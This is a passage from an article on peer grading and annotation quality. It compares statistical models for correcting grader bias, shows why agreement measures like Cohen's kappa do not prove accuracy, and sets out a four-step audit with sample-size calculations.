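But this test used the average student's grade as the "true" grade, not the staff's. In the first run, the median of four came within 10 points of the average student's grade 81% of the time. Kulkarni and colleagues found that, in the same run, the median of five came within 10 points of the staff grade only 57% of the time. Students agreed with each other much more than with staff, and the model's gains were in predicting the grades other students gave. Piech and colleagues defend their choice by blaming most of the gap on ambiguous rubrics. That is plausible, since staff often disagreed too, but it doesn't show how much closer the model came to the staff's grades.

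### Why the gain disappeared in Hamburg

Sajjadi, Alamgir and von Luxburg (2015), in *Peer Grading in a Course on Algorithms and Data Structures*, tried similar models at the University of Hamburg, where six teaching assistants also graded every submission. The 219 students worked in 79 groups on 19 exercises, such as designing an algorithm or proving that one works. Each submission received about six peer grades, and each student graded about 57 submissions over the semester.

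The models did very well on artificial data, where the best one was as accurate with four grades per submission as the plain mean was with nine. On the real grades, no model did better than the mean. Even when Sajjadi and colleagues used some of the assistants' grades to measure each student's bias, the corrected grades were no more accurate overall.

The researchers checked several possible reasons. The models had enough data, and they still worked on artificial data with skewed scores and 20 out of 100 graders answering at random. They also did better when the researchers added noise to the true grades, so inconsistency among the assistants was probably not the cause. Very few students seemed to grade at random.

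The explanation that fits best is that the models weren't suited to correcting the kind of mistakes Hamburg's students made. Few students had a bias of more than 10 points out of 100, but more than half had random errors of 14 points or more. If biases are typically 5 points and random errors 14, removing every bias would reduce a grader's typical error by only 6%. The worst errors occurred when many students gave full marks to wrong solutions that the assistants gave zero. When a student gives too high a grade because she missed the flaw in a proof, rather than because she is generous, her grades for other work don't help predict the error.

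Correcting for graders' harshness can make the final grades worse. Students with better homework marks gave somewhat lower grades, apparently because they found more of the flaws. A model that treats these students as harsh raises the grades they gave, which removes information the operator needs.

The tests also differed in ways that favored Piech and colleagues' model. It was compared with the median grade, and using the mean of four grades instead of the median would itself reduce the typical error by about 8% if errors follow a bell curve. More importantly, a grading mistake that most students made counted as an error in Hamburg but became part of the "true" grade in the Coursera test. That difference can't fully explain the results, because Sajjadi and colleagues also compared how the models ranked submissions, which a general shift in grades wouldn't affect, and found no gain there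 either.

Bias correction is therefore likely to help more when graders differ in taste or strictness, as they might about a design, than when they miss factual errors. Sajjadi and colleagues add that students accept a mean more easily than a grade from a complicated model.

### Weighting graders by their record

CrowdGrader's "vancouver" method gives more weight to grades from students who grade more accurately. Each grader's weight is proportional to 1 divided by the square of her typical error, so three graders with typical errors of 1, 2 and 2 points get weights of 67%, 17% and 17%. The software estimates these errors by comparing the grades each student gives with those other students give the same work.

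On artificial data, this method's typical error was 69% to 78% lower than that of a plain average. On four real assignments, its grades were closer to an expert's than the plain average was on one, and further off on the other three. De Alfaro and Shavlovsky suggest that many grading errors occurred because code wouldn't run on a particular grader's computer, which has little to do with how carefully that student usually grades.

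They also had pairs of identical submissions, because teammates each handed in a copy of their joint work. On two assignments with both kinds of test, the method gave identical submissions more similar grades than the average did, but its grades were further from the expert's. The samples were small (6 and 12 pairs), but they illustrate how grades can become more consistent and less accurate at the same time.

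A more recent review of 122 studies by Paul and colleagues found 27 that weighted graders by agreement with others, 22 that used past performance or similar measures of reputation, 21 that used calibration, and 11 that used authors' ratings of the reviews they received. Some of the reported gains are large. In one study, weighting by engagement and performance raised the correlation between peer and instructor grades from 0.46 to 0.77. But Paul and colleagues concluded that no method is best everywhere, and recommended starting with calibration and adding other methods as data on the graders accumulates.

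The review also reports that one model graded more accurately than teaching assistants once a submission had enough peer graders. *Better Peer Grading through Bayesian Inference* (Zarkoob, d'Eon and colleagues, 2022) found this in a simulated class where assistants also graded a quarter of the essays. With four peer grades per essay, the model was off by 0.41 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.48 for an assistant. Zarkoob and colleagues also tested the model on data from four real offerings of their course. It predicted peer grades better than a simpler model did, but they didn't have suitable staff grades to test its accuracy.

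### A bias that every grader shares

If the operator has only the graders' reports, none of these methods can remove a bias that all the graders share.

| | Grader A | Grader B | Grader C | Mean and median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay 1 | 65 | 70 | 75 | 70 |
| Essay 2 | 85 | 90 | 95 | 90 |

The essays may deserve 70 and 90, with grader A too harsh by 5 points, B accurate and C too generous by 5. Or they may deserve 60 and 80, with all three graders too generous, by 5, 10 and 15 points. Both explanations lead to the same grades, so no calculation on those grades can tell them apart. Piech and colleagues' model would rate the first explanation as more likely only because it assumes that graders' biases average zero.

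Adding graders doesn't remove a shared bias either. If everyone is 10 points too generous and also makes random errors of about 10 points, the mean is typically off by 14 points with one grader, 11 with five and 10 with a hundred. Weighting grades by reputation can increase the error, because in a class where most students give everything top marks, honest graders look inaccurate and their grades count for less.

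A uniform shift does no harm if the operator needs only a ranking. If she needs the grades themselves, she can measure the shift on a sample of staff-graded work and subtract it. But subtracting it won't correct errors that vary between submissions. Suppose students give every program 100, but a third of the programs deserve only 70. Subtracting the average error of 10 points would leave the sound programs 10 points too low and the flawed ones 20 points too high.

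### Why agreement can't stand in for accuracy

Operators often report how much their labelers agree, but labelers can agree on most items without looking at them. If two labelers each flag a random 5% of items as bad, on average they will both flag 0.25% of items and both pass 90.25%, so they will agree on 90.5%.

Cohen's kappa, a common measure, subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

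A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The numerator is the quantity that Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule pays for, and like that rule, kappa doesn't show whether labelers agree for the right reason. The table compares three pairs of labelers when 5% of items are actually bad.

| What both labelers do | Agreement | Kappa | Labels that are correct | Bad items each one catches |
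|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag a random 5% of items | 90.5% | 0 | 90.5% | 5% |
| Flag the same 5%, all of them good items | 100% | 1 | 90% | 0% |
| Judge honestly and are right 80% of the time | 68% | 0.10 | 80% | 80% |

The honest pair has the lowest agreement and accuracy, but it is the only pair that finds many bad items, while the pair with a perfect kappa finds none.

People can share a mistake of this kind without copying each other. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) gives the example of observers who define "student engagement" as raising a hand. They could agree on every student and still miss all those who are engaged but quiet.

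A low kappa is also hard to interpret when one label is rare. For *BAIT* (2026), a test of whether language models can spot triggers of cognitive bias, two people labeled 50 news articles for use of the bandwagon effect. They agreed on 45, but chance agreement was already 87%, so kappa was only 0.23. One person flagged three articles and the other flagged four, with only one in common. That is too few flagged articles to show whether they could recognize the effect.

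If one labeler gives every item the same label, kappa is always 0, even if nearly all the labels are right. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) had this problem and also reported plain agreement and Gwet's AC1, a measure that stays high when one label dominates. But the two random labelers in the table would score about 0.90 on AC1, so a high AC1 doesn't prove that the labels are good either.

Correlation has a different weakness as a measure of grading. If peers give every essay exactly 20 points more than staff do, the correlation is still 1, so an operator should also report the average difference and the typical size of the errors.

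### An audit in four steps

To judge the output, an operator needs evidence from outside the reports. She can run four tests in the following order.

| Test | Detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Random sample with trusted labels | The overall error rate, including mistakes that all graders share | Rare faults, and mistakes by the trusted checkers |
| 2. Empty submissions and planted errors | Graders who don't look, or who overlook a known fault | Generosity toward ordinary work, and faults nobody planted |
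| 3. A guesser that never sees the item | Quality measures and rewards that don't depend on looking | Whether anyone actually guessed |
| 4. Trend in top marks | Standards that slip over time | Inflation that was there from the start |

The random sample comes first because it measures accuracy directly. For 95% confidence, the number of items to check is about

1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *m*²

Here *p* is the expected error rate and *m* is the acceptable margin. To estimate an error rate of 10% to within 3 percentage points, the operator needs about 385 items, or about 280 if there are only 1,000 in total. Many checks are smaller, with a median sample of 200 items among the dataset papers that inspected only part of their data. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) calculate in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* that, at a 10% error rate, 200 items from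 a batch of 1,000 give a margin of 3.75 points and 100 items give 5.5.

The formula is unreliable when errors are very rare. If a checker finds no errors in 100 items, the formula gives a margin of zero, although the true rate could be as high as 3%. Klie and colleagues recommend exact methods instead. They also show that an operator who only has to accept or reject a batch can often check about half as many items by stopping as soon as the evidence is clear.

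The sample of work that gets checked must be random. Teaching assistants in Zarkoob and colleagues' course checked between 474 and 644 essays in each offering, which would have been plenty for a random sample. But they mostly chose essays with suspiciously high grades, conflicting grades or unreliable graders, so the results couldn't show how accurate the grades were overall.

The checkers also have to be right. The creators of TACRED, a dataset about relationships between people and organizations mentioned in text, inspected 300 items and estimated an error rate of 6.7%. Other researchers later checked the whole dataset and found a rate of 23.9%. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* uses this case to argue for larger samples, but chance is very unlikely to produce such a large gap in a random sample of 300. The two teams more likely sampled differently or disagreed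 about what counts as an error. Having two checkers label part of the sample independently, without seeing the original labels, would reveal some of these disagreements.

The operator should break the results down by type of item, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. Piech and colleagues noticed that students graded weak work too high and strong work too low. The breakdown will be rough for rare labels. If 10% of items are bad, a sample of 385 contains about 39 bad ones, so the operator can estimate the share that workers catch only to within about 13 percentage points. Adding items that workers disagreed about would turn up more bad ones, but the operator has to leave the added items out of the overall error rate.

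The second test fills part of that gap by creating faulty items on purpose. Blank submissions test whether graders open the work at all, and some of Coursera's graders gave them passing grades. If 20 graders all fail a blank submission, the share who would pass one could still be as high as 14%. If 59 graders all fail it, that limit drops to 5%.

Graders who reject a blank page may still miss a subtler fault. To measure this, the operator can give some graders a correct program and others a copy with a single fault worth 20 points. If the average grades differ by only 5 points, graders are deducting a quarter of what they should. A course can't run this test often, because the planted programs use up reviews that classmates were waiting for and students may learn to recognize them.

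For the third test, the operator uses only existing data to calculate how well someone would have done by always giving the most common label or the average grade. In Hamburg, a student who gave every submission 72 out of 100 would typically have missed the average peer grade by about 22 points. Many of the real students did better, but not by a wide margin, since more than half missed it by 14 points or more.

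The operator should also calculate what the guesser would earn. If it earns as much as an honest grader, the reward is unsafe even when the current grades are good, because graders may discover the same shortcut later. The guesser can use other clues that graders have, as the program that played the ESP Game did with taboo words. A guesser that uses only each essay's length can show whether graders might be agreeing about length.

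For the fourth test, the operator tracks the share of graders who give top marks to everything, which revealed the slide in the CrowdGrader class. She should also track the spread of grades, because graders who hedge toward the average will narrow it without giving more top marks. Small changes in the share mean little, since in a class of 83 where it is usually 30%, it can move by about 10 points in either direction just because of which submissions students happen to receive.

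A clear rise may still mean only that the work got better or the assignments got easier. On a labeling project, the operator can check by mixing the same items into the work every month. In a course, staff can grade random samples from an early and a late assignment and see whether the gap between peer and staff grades has grown. If peer grades typically differ from staff grades by 12 points, 30 submissions from each assignment are enough to detect growth of about 6 points or more.
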